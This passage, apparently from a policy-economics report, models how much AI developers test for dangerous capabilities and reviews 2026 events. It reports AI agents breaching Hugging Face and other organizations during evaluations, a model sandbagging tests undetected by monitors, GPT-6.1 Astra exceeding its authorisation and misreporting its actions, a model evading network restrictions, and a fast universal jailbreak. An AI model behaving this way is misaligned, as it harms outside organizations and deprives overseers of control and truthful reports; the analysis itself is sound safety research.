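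A little evidence comes from experiments with people as well as from mathematical models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 paper, had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a race, and found that falling behind led them to choose unsafe development. However, a laboratory game is very different from a company's release decision.

### Anthropic ties delay to its lead

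In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy with this problem in mind. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes delay depend on competitors.

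The new commitments concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, until its own protections are at least as good. If a competitor only adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to do so, but not necessarily a delay. Anthropic's July 2026 version of the policy still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

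Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the change as dropping the pledge to pause. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) described it as narrowing the conditions for delay, which seems closer, since Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. Delay costs it relatively little in both. When Anthropic has a long lead, no competitor is close enough to take its customers, and when its competitors are equally careful, it loses less by being careful itself.

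Anthropic gives a different reason: the overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds that tests often can't show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold, which makes it hard to persuade others to act. It also cites an anti-regulatory political climate and protections that a company may be unable to provide alone. Semafor reports that an executive told *TIME* it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

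The argument is partly right. If a rival's model is more dangerous, customers who switch to it add to the harm, and R no longer simply cancels out. Delay would then harm society more than the formula implies. But the rival's model will usually be on sale whether or not the careful developer delays, so someone planning an attack can use it either way. Every developer can also make the same argument about the others. And it is a much stronger argument against an open-ended pause than against a few more weeks of testing, which would reduce a developer's lead much less. Some developers did pause or hold models back in 2026 without any law forcing them to, so competition doesn't determine every decision.

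### When testing harms outsiders

Another week of testing can hurt people through the tests themselves, as well as through delay. To find out whether a model can attack computer systems, testers have to encourage it to try, and in 2026 some models attacked real organizations during their tests.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cyber evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations in misconfigured evaluations going back to April, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. None of these organizations had agreed to take part in a test, so their losses were an externality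 of the testing.

Suppose such accidents cost outsiders an average of $30 million for each week of testing. Society's weekly cost then rises from $21 million to $51 million, and the amount of testing that is best for society falls from 9.56 weeks to 7.78. If the developer pays none of this, its own weekly cost stays at $51 million and it tests for as long as before. Its weekly cost now equals society's, but it still tests 6.4 weeks too little because it expects to pay for only 4% of the harm from a miss.

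Making the developer pay for these accidents could backfire. If it had to cover the full $30 million, a week of testing would cost it $81 million, and it would test for only 0.42 weeks, or about three days. The total social loss, counting the accidents, would rise from about $2.6 billion to $4.1 billion, because the shorter testing would cause fewer accidents but miss many more dangers.

That calculation assumes the developer can avoid accidents only by testing less. Isolating the tests properly would be better. If isolation cost another $5 million a week and prevented accidents entirely, the best amount of testing for society would go back up to 9.13 weeks. A developer that had to pay for either isolation or accidents would choose isolation and test for 1.16 weeks. But without internet access, an isolated model can't use some of the tools it would have after release, so a safer test may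 also reveal less.

### Testing while the model is still in training

Since delay is nearly all of the weekly cost, the developer would test far more if testing didn't hold up the release. If it could do all of its testing alongside development, the weekly cost would be $1 million for both the developer and society, ignoring accidents. In the illustrative example, the developer's best amount of testing rises from 1.35 weeks to 9.2, and society's rises from 9.56 to 15.6.

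The developer would still test too little, but this would matter much less. After 9.2 weeks of testing, the chance of missing a danger is 1%, and the total social loss is $59 million. Although the developer is following its own interests, this loss is lower than the $243 million under society's best plan when testing delays the release.

Preparation is the easiest part of testing for a developer to move earlier. Before the model is ready, the developer can write the tasks, hire the experts and build the agent software, and try out the tasks and software on an older model to find faulty questions and scoring errors. METR's agent for speeding up kernels, for instance, worked with several different models.

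Finding no dangerous capabilities in an unfinished model might mean very little, because the final stages of training can add a lot of capability, as they did for GPT-4 in METR's experiments. Developers also can't keep repeating every test as the model improves. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months' worth of improvements made after the initial training to six, or less if the scale of training had grown fourfold. The shorter interval had forced its teams to put frequent testing ahead of other work.

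Some tests take too long to finish before the next model is released. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial of whether its models could help with biological weapons, and says that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. If a study finds that the old model is dangerous, the developer has reason to worry about the next one too, but a reassuring result doesn't show that the next model is safe.

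Early testing can also weaken the case for testing the finished model. Suppose that three in ten dangers appear only in the last stage of training, and that early tests work normally on the other seven. The developer does 8.5 weeks of early testing at $1 million a week and finds nearly all the dangers present at that stage. When the model is finished, 31% of the original risk remains. Another week of testing would save the developer at most $31 million and cost it $51 million, so it releases the model without testing the final version. The total social loss is $1.56 billion, well below the original $2.58 billion, but about seven more weeks of testing the finished model would still benefit society on balance.

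## Can a developer be better off not knowing?

In the illustrative example, the developer removes any danger it finds at no cost. In reality, the necessary safeguards are expensive. Engineers have to build filters, the model then refuses some customers' legitimate requests, and the developer has to delay sales until the work is done. The next model will probably have the same ability, so the developer may need the same safeguards on everything it releases afterwards.

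Call all this the remediation cost, M, with M_P for what it costs the developer and M_S for what it costs society. The developer now pays M_P when testing finds a danger and H_P, its expected share of the harm, when testing misses one:

L_P(t) = C_P·t + q·[e^(−kt)·H_P + (1 − e^(−kt))·M_P]

A finding therefore saves the developer only H_P − M_P, and its best effort is the old formula with that difference in place of H_P:

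t_P = (1/k)·ln(kq(H_P − M_P)/C_P)

The table uses the illustrative figures, with H_P at $4 billion, and assumes that remediation costs society as much as it costs the developer.

| Remediation cost (illustrative) | Developer's best effort (weeks) | Society's best effort (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 9.56 |
| $500 million | 1.08 | 9.55 |
| $1 billion | 0.77 | 9.54 |
| $1.5 billion | 0.41 | 9.53 |
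| $1.96 billion | 0 | 9.52 |

If remediation costs $1.96 billion, the developer stops testing altogether, and the total social loss rises from about $2.6 billion to $5 billion. That remediation cost is large, but a developer that loses $50 million for each week of delay would lose about as much from 39 weeks off the market. The amount of testing that is best for society barely changes, because $2 billion is small next to $100 billion of harm. Even if remediation cost society $50 billion, 8.2 weeks of testing would still be best.

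Cheaper safeguards therefore lead to more testing. If better filters cut the remediation cost from $1.96 billion to $1 billion, the developer would go from no testing to about five days of it, even if the tests and the law stayed the same.

If fixing the problem would cost more than $4 billion, the developer wouldn't act on a finding even if it already had one, because the fix would cost more than the developer's share of the harm.

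### Knowledge that other people can use

A finding can't make a developer worse off if the developer is free to ignore it. Suppose remediation costs $5 billion and nobody outside the company will learn what the testers found. The developer releases the model anyway, so the finding has no value to the developer but does no harm either. The developer can expect to be better off not knowing only if it has reason to think the finding will change what other people do.

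A developer can be better off not knowing that its model is dangerous if test records could be used against it in court. If the model later causes a disaster, a record showing that the company knew of the danger would help the victims' lawyers much more than one showing that it never looked. Suppose such a record raises the developer's chance of having to pay damages from 20% to 60%. Releasing a model it knows to be dangerous would then have an expected cost of 60% of its $20 billion in assets, or $12 billion, so it would spend the $5 billion to fix the problem instead. If it had never found out, its expected cost would have been $4 billion. Knowing leaves it $1 billion worse off, so it would turn down even a free test.

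Society benefits greatly when the developer fixes the model, but the threat that makes the developer act on a finding also gives it a reason not to test.

Companies in other industries have had to answer in court for what they knew. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) cites litigation over medicines, medical devices, cars and tobacco, including a trial over the painkiller Vioxx. For an AI developer, an ambiguous test result may be the most awkward kind, because it may be too weak to justify holding back a profitable model but strong enough to look bad to a jury later.

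### What counts as careful

Whether a developer is better off not knowing depends heavily on how the law treats ignorance. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) and *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1992) analyze this question for accidents in general. Both consider an uninsured injurer (someone who might cause an accident) that is risk-neutral, meaning it treats a gamble as equivalent to its average cost.

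Under strict liability, both find that the injurer investigates exactly as much as it should. Its total costs are the same as society's, so information that lowers one lowers the other by the same amount. Negligence is more complicated, so an example helps. Its figures for care come from Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002), and the uncertainty about the danger is added here.

Suppose an accident would do $100 of harm. Its chance is 15% with no care, 10% with moderate care, which costs $3, and 8% with high care, which costs $6. Moderate care is best, with an expected total cost of $3 + $10 = $13. Suppose also that there is an even chance that the activity is harmless. An injurer that doesn't know whether it is harmless does best to take no care, with an average loss of $7.50. One that knows takes moderate care in the dangerous case and none in the harmless one, which lowers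 the average loss to $6.50, so finding out is worth $1 to society.

What it is worth to the injurer varies with the rule:

| Rule | Injurer's cost if it doesn't find out | Cost if it does | Gain from finding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $7.50 | $6.50 | $1.00 |
| Negligence, with care judged against the true danger | $3.00 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Negligence, with failure to investigate counted as careless | $7.50 | $1.50 | $6.00 |
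| Negligence, with care judged by what the injurer knew | $0 | $1.50 | −$1.50 |

In the second row, the ignorant injurer takes moderate care every time and avoids liability. An informed injurer takes that care only when it is needed, so knowing is worth $1.50 to it. It would therefore pay $1.20 for an investigation worth only $1 to society. Kaplow and Shavell found that a negligence rule can produce too much investigation in this way. An injurer that has taken due care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it ignores the victims' losses when it works out what information is worth.

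The gain is larger still in the third row. If the duty to investigate applied only when investigating was worthwhile for society, the injurer would make the right choice. Shavell's 1992 article compares several such versions of negligence and concludes that the outcome depends on the details of the rule, according to *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014).

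Only the last row rewards ignorance. Under it, an injurer that doesn't know about a danger has no duty to guard against it, so finding out only creates an expense. The illustrative AI developer has a remediation cost of $2 billion. If a court judges the developer only by what it knew, it owes nothing for a danger it missed but must spend $2 billion on one it found. A free test that caught every danger would therefore cost the developer 5% × $2 billion = $100 million on average.

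AI developers seem unlikely to investigate too much. Kaplow and Shavell's result concerns an injurer that must pay for all the harm if it is careless, whereas the illustrative developer expects to pay for only 4% of the harm. They also find that people spend too much on legal advice about the mistakes courts are likely to make, under both strict liability and negligence, and this result may matter more. A developer could similarly put its effort into the tests that a judge will recognise and neglect the ones most likely to reveal dangerous capabilities.

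### Insurance can make a surprise look worse

The 1992 results leave out liability insurance, which most businesses have. Bajtelsmit and Thistle add it and make the injurer risk-averse. They assume that information is free and perfect, that the injurer can pay for the harm in full, and that courts make no mistakes. They also assume that insurers charge exactly the expected cost of claims and can see how much care their customers take.

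They find that a risk-averse injurer under strict liability still wants to know if it has no insurance, but may not if it is insured. Suppose the illustrative developer has a remediation cost of $2 billion and a free, perfect test. If it doesn't test, it can insure its expected liability for 5% × $4 billion = $200 million. If it does test, there is a 95% chance that it owes nothing and a 5% chance that it must spend $2 billion on the fix. Testing lowers its average cost to $100 million, but a sufficiently cautious company would rather pay a predictable $200 million than risk having to pay $2 billion.

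Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this gamble classification risk, because testing sorts the injurer into a low-cost or a high-cost class. They count it as a real cost, so under strict liability an injurer that declines to find out also makes the right choice for society. That conclusion depends on the injurer paying for all the harm, so it doesn't carry over to the AI example, where a finding would save outsiders about $96 billion that the developer doesn't count.

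The insurer could also remove the gamble. Bajtelsmit and Thistle propose a policy under which everyone pays the same premium, and the insurer reimburses the cost of extra care taken by those who find out that their activity is dangerous. The AI developer would pay a premium of about $100 million, and the insurer would cover the $2 billion fix if testing found a danger. Knowing would then be cheaper than not knowing. But the insurer would have to tell a real danger from an invented one, and a good fix from a token one, which would be hard in a market with little experience of either.

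### A duty to publish can reduce what there is to publish

Customers, regulators and possible victims can all use published test results, but Polinsky and Shavell show why a legal duty to publish them may backfire.

In the model, each firm sells a product of unknown riskiness and can pay to learn how risky it is. The harm falls on the firm's own customers, who know neither the risk nor whether the firm has investigated. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm reveals good news and withholds bad news. Customers are only somewhat suspicious of silence, because a silent firm may not have investigated.

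In an illustrative case, half of all products are dangerous. A product that customers know to be safe earns $100 million, and one they know to be dangerous earns $20 million. If they are unsure, it earns an amount between the two, in proportion to how likely they think it is to be safe. Two of every four firms test. On average, one finds that its product is safe and publishes the result, while the other finds a danger and says nothing, as do the two firms that didn't test. On average, two of the three products without published results are therefore dangerous, and customers who work this out will pay enough for each of the three to earn about $47 million.

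A firm that tests has an even chance of earning $100 million or $47 million, an average of $73 million. A firm that doesn't test earns $47 million, so testing is worth about $27 million.

Now suppose the law requires firms to publish whatever they find. A tested product earns either $100 million or $20 million, which averages $60 million. An untested one also earns $60 million, because customers now take silence to mean only that the firm hasn't tested, so the firm gains nothing by testing. (In Polinsky and Shavell's own model, testing keeps some value because a firm that knows the risk can set a better price.) The duty to publish has lowered the payoff from testing because the firm can no longer hide a bad result and customers no longer penalise it for having no result.

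Polinsky and Shavell find that disclosing what firms already know is always better, but that requiring disclosure can lead firms to test less. Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can therefore be better overall, so they don't conclude that disclosure should be voluntary. The result is the same under negligence, because firms take due care and so avoid liability. Under strict liability the two regimes are equivalent, because customers expect compensation and so don't care about the risk.

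Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) concludes instead that people investigate too much when disclosure is voluntary, and that sellers should have to disclose. In both papers, firms investigate more when they can keep the results to themselves, but the papers differ on whether the extra investigation is worthwhile. It very probably is for a developer that would test for nine and a half weeks if it could withhold the results, but only a week and a half if it had to disclose them.

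The model must be applied to AI with some care, because many victims of a dangerous capability would not be customers. But regulators, journalists and large business customers can respond to a published finding as buyers do in the model, and people outside the company often can't tell how much effort went into a test. A developer that tested thoroughly and found something may then seem more dangerous than a rival that barely tested. Strict liability solves this problem in Polinsky and Shavell's model, but it wouldn't for AI, because victims could expect little compensation and regulators would still react to the finding.

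Polinsky and Shavell also argue that a duty to publish would do no harm if a regulator could require the right amount of testing, because the firm could no longer respond by testing less. But they doubt that regulators know enough to do this well. US rules, for example, make bicycle manufacturers test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for anyone heavier.

### What makes ignorance expensive

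Courts can close the loophole in the last row of the liability table by treating a failure to test as negligence in itself. A developer could then no longer defend itself by saying it didn't know about the danger. This works only under a negligence rule, since under strict liability the developer owes damages whether it tested or not.

A duty to test also works only up to a point, because the developer can choose to break it and risk the liability. The illustrative developer with a remediation cost of $2 billion would otherwise do no testing and face an expected liability of $200 million. If it could escape liability for a missed danger by testing for long enough and fixing what it found, it would meet a required period of up to about 2.5 weeks. Testing for that long would cut the total social loss from $5 billion to about $1.6 billion. If the court demanded four weeks, the developer would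 go back to not testing. A court would also have to judge the quality of the tests, because a company that prefers not to know can run weak ones for any required period.

Another approach is a precautionary rule that requires safeguards unless testing has ruled out the danger, so a developer that doesn't test has to pay for them. Without the rule, the developer in the example would not spend $2 billion on safeguards for an untested model, because they would reduce its expected liability by only $200 million. Society would be better off if it did, since the expected harm without safeguards is $5 billion.

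Once safeguards are compulsory for untested models, the developer can avoid them by testing. If 9.5 weeks with no findings were enough to lift the requirement, testing would cost about $490 million. The one-in-twenty chance of having to pay for the safeguards anyway would raise the expected total to about $590 million, far less than the $2 billion the safeguards cost. The developer now has a strong motive to test, because the model is probably safe and testing can show that. If the safeguards instead cost less than about $510 million, the developer would install them without testing, which would also prevent the harm.

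This reply doesn't depend on damages, so it works under strict liability, either kind of negligence, or no liability at all. It also still holds if developers have a duty to publish, because having no result is now worse for them than having a good one.

Somebody has to enforce the rule, though, and a company can change a rule it wrote itself. The standard of proof also has to be attainable. Anthropic has said that tests often can't show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold. If no amount of testing could rule out a danger, the developer would have to pay for the safeguards anyway, and would again gain nothing from testing.

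Findings can also be useful to the developer. A model that is good at breaking into computers is also good at finding security holes to fix, and the developer can sell that service to vetted customers or use it on its own systems. If a finding brought in $500 million this way, the illustrative developer with a remediation cost of $2 billion would test for 0.41 weeks instead of not at all. This motive exists under every liability rule, and a duty to publish does little to weaken it, since the developer has to tell customers what the model can do to sell the service. Thorough test records can also help the developer in court, but mainly under negligence, where it needs to show it took reasonable care.

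The commercial motive, however, is strongest for skills such as hacking, which have large lawful markets and which a developer may well discover anyway while improving the model's programming. A developer guided by what it can sell would have little reason to test whether a model can help make a dangerous virus, because the lawful market for such help is tiny and the tests are slow and expensive.

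## Do developers in fact test too little?

Developers have an incentive to test too little, because they expect to pay for only a little of the harm from a missed capability, lose money while they test, and may not welcome what they find. But companies don't always follow their incentives, and the people who run them may care about more than profit.

Evidence of how much developers test could come from the time and money they spend on tests, from outsiders who find dangerous capabilities the developer missed, or from testing that shrinks as competition grows. None of this directly measures the gap between how much developers test and how much would be best for society. The best amount depends on the chance that the model is dangerous (q), how fast testing works (k) and how much harm a miss would do (H), and nobody knows any of these.

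The length of a test doesn't by itself show whether a developer tested enough. With the other illustrative figures unchanged, one week of testing is far too little if the model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, but exactly right for society if the chance is about 1 in 1,400. Even six months would be too short if testing worked at a fifth of the assumed speed, because the best amount for society would then rise from 9.56 weeks to almost 32.

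Later discoveries are also hard to interpret. One miss doesn't prove that a developer tested too little, because even the testing effort that is best for society misses 0.84% of dangers. A long run of releases without a known miss doesn't prove that the developer tested enough either, because dangerous models can be rare and hard to find. In the illustrative example, 2.6% of the models that pass the developer's 1.35 weeks of testing are still dangerous. Retesting about 38 of them with perfect tests would find one dangerous model on average, with a 37% chance of finding none.

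Shorter testing might simply mean better testing, since faster methods need fewer weeks.

### What companies promise

Twelve of the companies that made safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul have published safety frameworks, which describe how they look for severe risks and what they will do about them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the point, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. Vague wording such as "may consider" lowers the score. One researcher scored each criterion, and two more reviewed all the scores. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped one of the companies, G42, write its framework.

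To do well on one criterion, elicitation, a framework has to explain why the company's tests would bring out at least as much capability as an attacker could, given the attacker's resources and methods. The company might fine-tune the model for the dangerous task, for example, or test a version that doesn't refuse requests. The framework should also give details, such as how much computing power the fine-tuning used.

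| Company | Whole framework | Elicitation matches attackers | Regular retesting | Outsiders repeat the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 90% | 0% | 25% |
| G42 | 24% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
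| NVIDIA | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The median score for elicitation is 37.5%, about twice the median for whole frameworks, so elicitation is one of the frameworks' stronger areas. OpenAI scored highest because its framework describes several methods in expert detail. Anthropic and Microsoft recognise that tests have to match realistic attackers but give no quantities. Five frameworks don't mention the issue.

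These scores are for documents, and a company's practice may be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues point out that detailed promises can expose a company to liability, which gives it a reason to promise less than it does. A company can also do less than it promises. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a published report on a model), although xAI promised in its framework to share test results. A draft of the framework had included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyber capabilities. The final version, published a month after Grok 4 came out, had none.

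A company's score on this criterion is also weak evidence of how much testing it will do. A company could score 90% by describing excellent methods and then spend only two days using them.

### From six months to a few days

People involved in OpenAI's testing made roughly this accusation in April 2025. The *Financial Times* spoke to eight people familiar with the matter and reported that staff and other groups had recently been given just days to evaluate new models, with fewer resources than before, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had days for OpenAI's o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI. One current tester called the change "reckless", according to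 City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

All three articles summarise the same investigation, so they count as one piece of evidence. Testers who are unhappy with their employer may also be more willing to talk to a newspaper. Still, these people were close to the work. The teaching model also predicts both the change and the reason they gave for it if delay starts to hurt the developer more.

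Better methods seem unlikely to have made a short test good enough. Suppose that six months was exactly right for GPT-4. On the illustrative figures for harm, risk and delay, one week would then be right for o3 only if testing had become more than fifty times as fast at finding dangers. Automated tests and reusable agent software must have saved some time, but a speedup that large is a lot to expect in about two years. AISI's results also suggest that longer testing is more useful for newer models, at least for hacking.

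Part of the cut in testing time may have innocent explanations, though they seem unlikely to explain most of it. The six months may not have been six months of full-time testing. Testers also knew more about OpenAI's models by 2025, and if they had found an earlier model safe, a slightly stronger one was less likely to be dangerous.

The Digital Speaker's *OpenAI's Safety Gamble*, a blog post about the same investigation, adds that testers took two months to uncover some of the threats from GPT-4. This is one anecdote from a weak source, but if it is true, a test lasting a few days would probably have missed those threats. With the illustrative k of 0.5, testers would find half of all dangers within ten days and about 99% within two months, so a danger that takes two months to find fits better with the slower curves described earlier.

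Developers also describe their testing in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports five evaluations of hacking ability, as well as outside tests by AISI on practice networks. Anthropic concludes that the model is better at hacking than Opus 4.8 but far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting the flaws it finds. Readers can see which skills Anthropic tested, but to judge how much effort went into the tests, they would also need to know the hours, attempts and tokens behind each score.

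Some of what developers publish is unflattering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can deliberately do badly on a test without its monitors noticing, which makes a low score less reassuring. OpenAI found this in tests where it pushed the model to evade the monitors, and it found Astra better behaved overall than the previous model. OpenAI also had to correct Astra's published results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, 19 days after release because it had set up the test wrongly. HealthBench doesn't measure dangerous capabilities, but a similar mistake in a hacking test could hide a dangerous capability.

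### What outsiders have found

Outside testers can check a developer's work, but their access before release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. Even a short test can be enough to find a flaw. The Decoder reports that when AISI tested GPT-5.5, it took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a way past the model's safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

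This was a failure of the safeguards, not a missed capability. It is still fairly strong evidence that the safeguards were tested too little, because six hours of expert work costs almost nothing compared with a week's delay. AISI's testers may be unusually good at this, and failed attempts get less publicity than successful ones. Even so, if experts can find a hole this large in six hours, a few more days of testing would very likely have been worth it for society.

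Outsiders can also get a different answer because they ask a different question. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company calls Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best does what people intend. In simulations based on the Hugging Face attack, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But AISI found Astra *more* likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through the software or suppliers it relies on, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. AISI's tests were simulations too. Both results can be right, since the situations differed, but anyone who saw only OpenAI's would have had too rosy a picture. (Both concern what the model tends to do, which is a separate question from what it can do.)

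Outside testers sometimes find little additional capability, as METR did in two attempts to get more out of leading models. If developers routinely left a lot of capability undiscovered, METR should have found more, at least on software tasks.

The published findings are also probably incomplete. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks and found none in which the developer promises to let outside testers write their reports without interference, and METR needed OpenAI's approval for one of its reports. Still, a developer that gives outsiders access deserves some credit for what they find, because their work is part of the total testing done before release.

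### OpenAI slows down

The best evidence against a shortfall in testing comes from the summer of 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

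OpenAI hadn't confirmed that Astra could do either, but it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. In effect, it held itself to the precautionary rule described earlier. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

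OpenAI also kept testing Astra long after a developer that preferred not to know the results would have stopped. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can write attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. So it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra found and used two others that nobody had known about. Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating.

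Training slowed as well. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face attack and the early results for Astra. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. OpenAI gave no total cost, but wrote that securing its research had caused "great cost and delays". It estimated that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. At the illustrative $50 million a week, a two-week pause would cost $100 million if it delayed the release by the full two weeks.

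OpenAI released Astra on September 3 but initially reserved its most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI acknowledges in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the limits will prevent some agencies and businesses from using the model to fix weaknesses in their own systems.

On September 28, news came that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in OpenAI's own tests the model sometimes went beyond what it was authorised to do and didn't always accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes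 that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. That was an awkward time to lose a flagship product. A three-month delay would have an illustrative cost of about $650 million.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic paused some of its training and evaluations in 2026, although in February it had weakened its formal commitment to pause.

### Why hold back?

A company that gives up revenue for safety must think it has more to lose by going ahead. If shelving GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI $650 million, then OpenAI valued what it avoided at at least $650 million. That could include damages, lost customers, new regulation, or harm to other people. But this doesn't show that OpenAI gave harm to others as much weight as society would.

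The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's leaders care about the harm itself. OpenAI published the framework with the Critical threshold in December 2023, long before any of its models came close to that threshold. No law required it to announce on August 7 that it couldn't rule out something it hadn't yet confirmed. It also kept testing Astra when a bad result would be expensive.

Ordinary commercial motives explain the shelving of GPT-6.1 quite well, though. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is a bad product, and it would hurt OpenAI's own customers first. Shavell's point about customers applies here, but it doesn't extend to tests for dangers that mostly threaten outsiders.

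OpenAI tested Astra's hacking skills partly for commercial reasons, since it planned to offer them to selected defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Its thoroughness in that case is therefore weak evidence of how long it would spend testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Fear of regulation is also a plausible motive, since OpenAI was under growing scrutiny, told the White House about its plans and promised to work with government agencies on testing. But its statements contain no direct evidence of this, and a company that simply wanted to be responsible would probably have done the same.

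The timing of OpenAI's changes points most clearly to incidents as the cause. The company tightened its rules right after the Hugging Face attack. It acknowledged that until then it had monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run or evaluation that used tools. After another model got around its network restrictions on September 20, OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had further precautions in place. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes but that the run continued for about another two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause work within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert unless they could show the alert was false.

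Test results led to OpenAI's August 7 decision about Astra and to its shelving of GPT-6.1, which wasn't the model involved on September 20. Incidents therefore don't explain everything, though they may have made OpenAI readier to act on such results. Two months of evidence is too little to tell whether OpenAI was mainly responding to bad publicity or was worried about harm to others. If it was mainly responding to publicity, its testing should shrink once the attention fades. If it was worried about harm, it should test as thoroughly for dangers that have never made the news.

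Much of this restraint also doesn't involve elicitation. Isolating tests, monitoring models and pausing training all reduce risk, but they don't reveal what a model can do. Some of the pauses stopped evaluations, so the developer will know less until they resume. These examples also leave out companies that barely test, because a developer can act on a dangerous capability only after finding it. The companies that hold models back are therefore among those that tested enough to find something.

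### A shortfall, or only a reason for one?

The evidence that developers have an incentive to test too little is much stronger than the evidence that any particular company does so. The clearest sign of a shortfall is the reported cut in testing at OpenAI in 2025. If the report was accurate, o3 probably got less testing than was best for society, because only an implausibly large improvement in testing methods could have made up for the cut. The quick jailbreak of GPT-5.5 suggests that safeguards were tested too little as well.

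None of this evidence suggests that developers test too much for dangerous capabilities. The steps OpenAI took in 2026 were expensive, but it took them after finding serious problems, so they aren't evidence that the search went on too long. If developers are testing the wrong amount, they are more likely to be testing too little. Nobody can say how large any shortfall is without much better estimates of q, k and H.

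The size of any shortfall probably varies a lot. In August 2026, OpenAI had strong reasons to test Astra's hacking skills thoroughly, because there had been a recent attack, officials were watching and customers were paying for those skills. It may have done fairly close to the right amount of testing. A large shortfall is more likely for biological weapons, where tests are slow and there is little to sell, and at the five companies whose frameworks don't address whether their tests match what an attacker could do.

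## Would liability make developers test enough?

The illustrative developer expects to pay for only 4% of the harm from a missed danger. If the law ensured that it would pay up to the limit of its assets, its best testing time would rise from 1.35 weeks to 4.57 weeks. If it also had enough money to pay for the full $100 billion in harm, it would test for 7.78 weeks.

The last 1.8 weeks of the shortfall come from the cost of delay, which liability doesn't change. These weeks matter much less than the rest, because with 7.78 weeks of testing the total social loss would be $265 million, about $23 million above the minimum.

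### Care and assets

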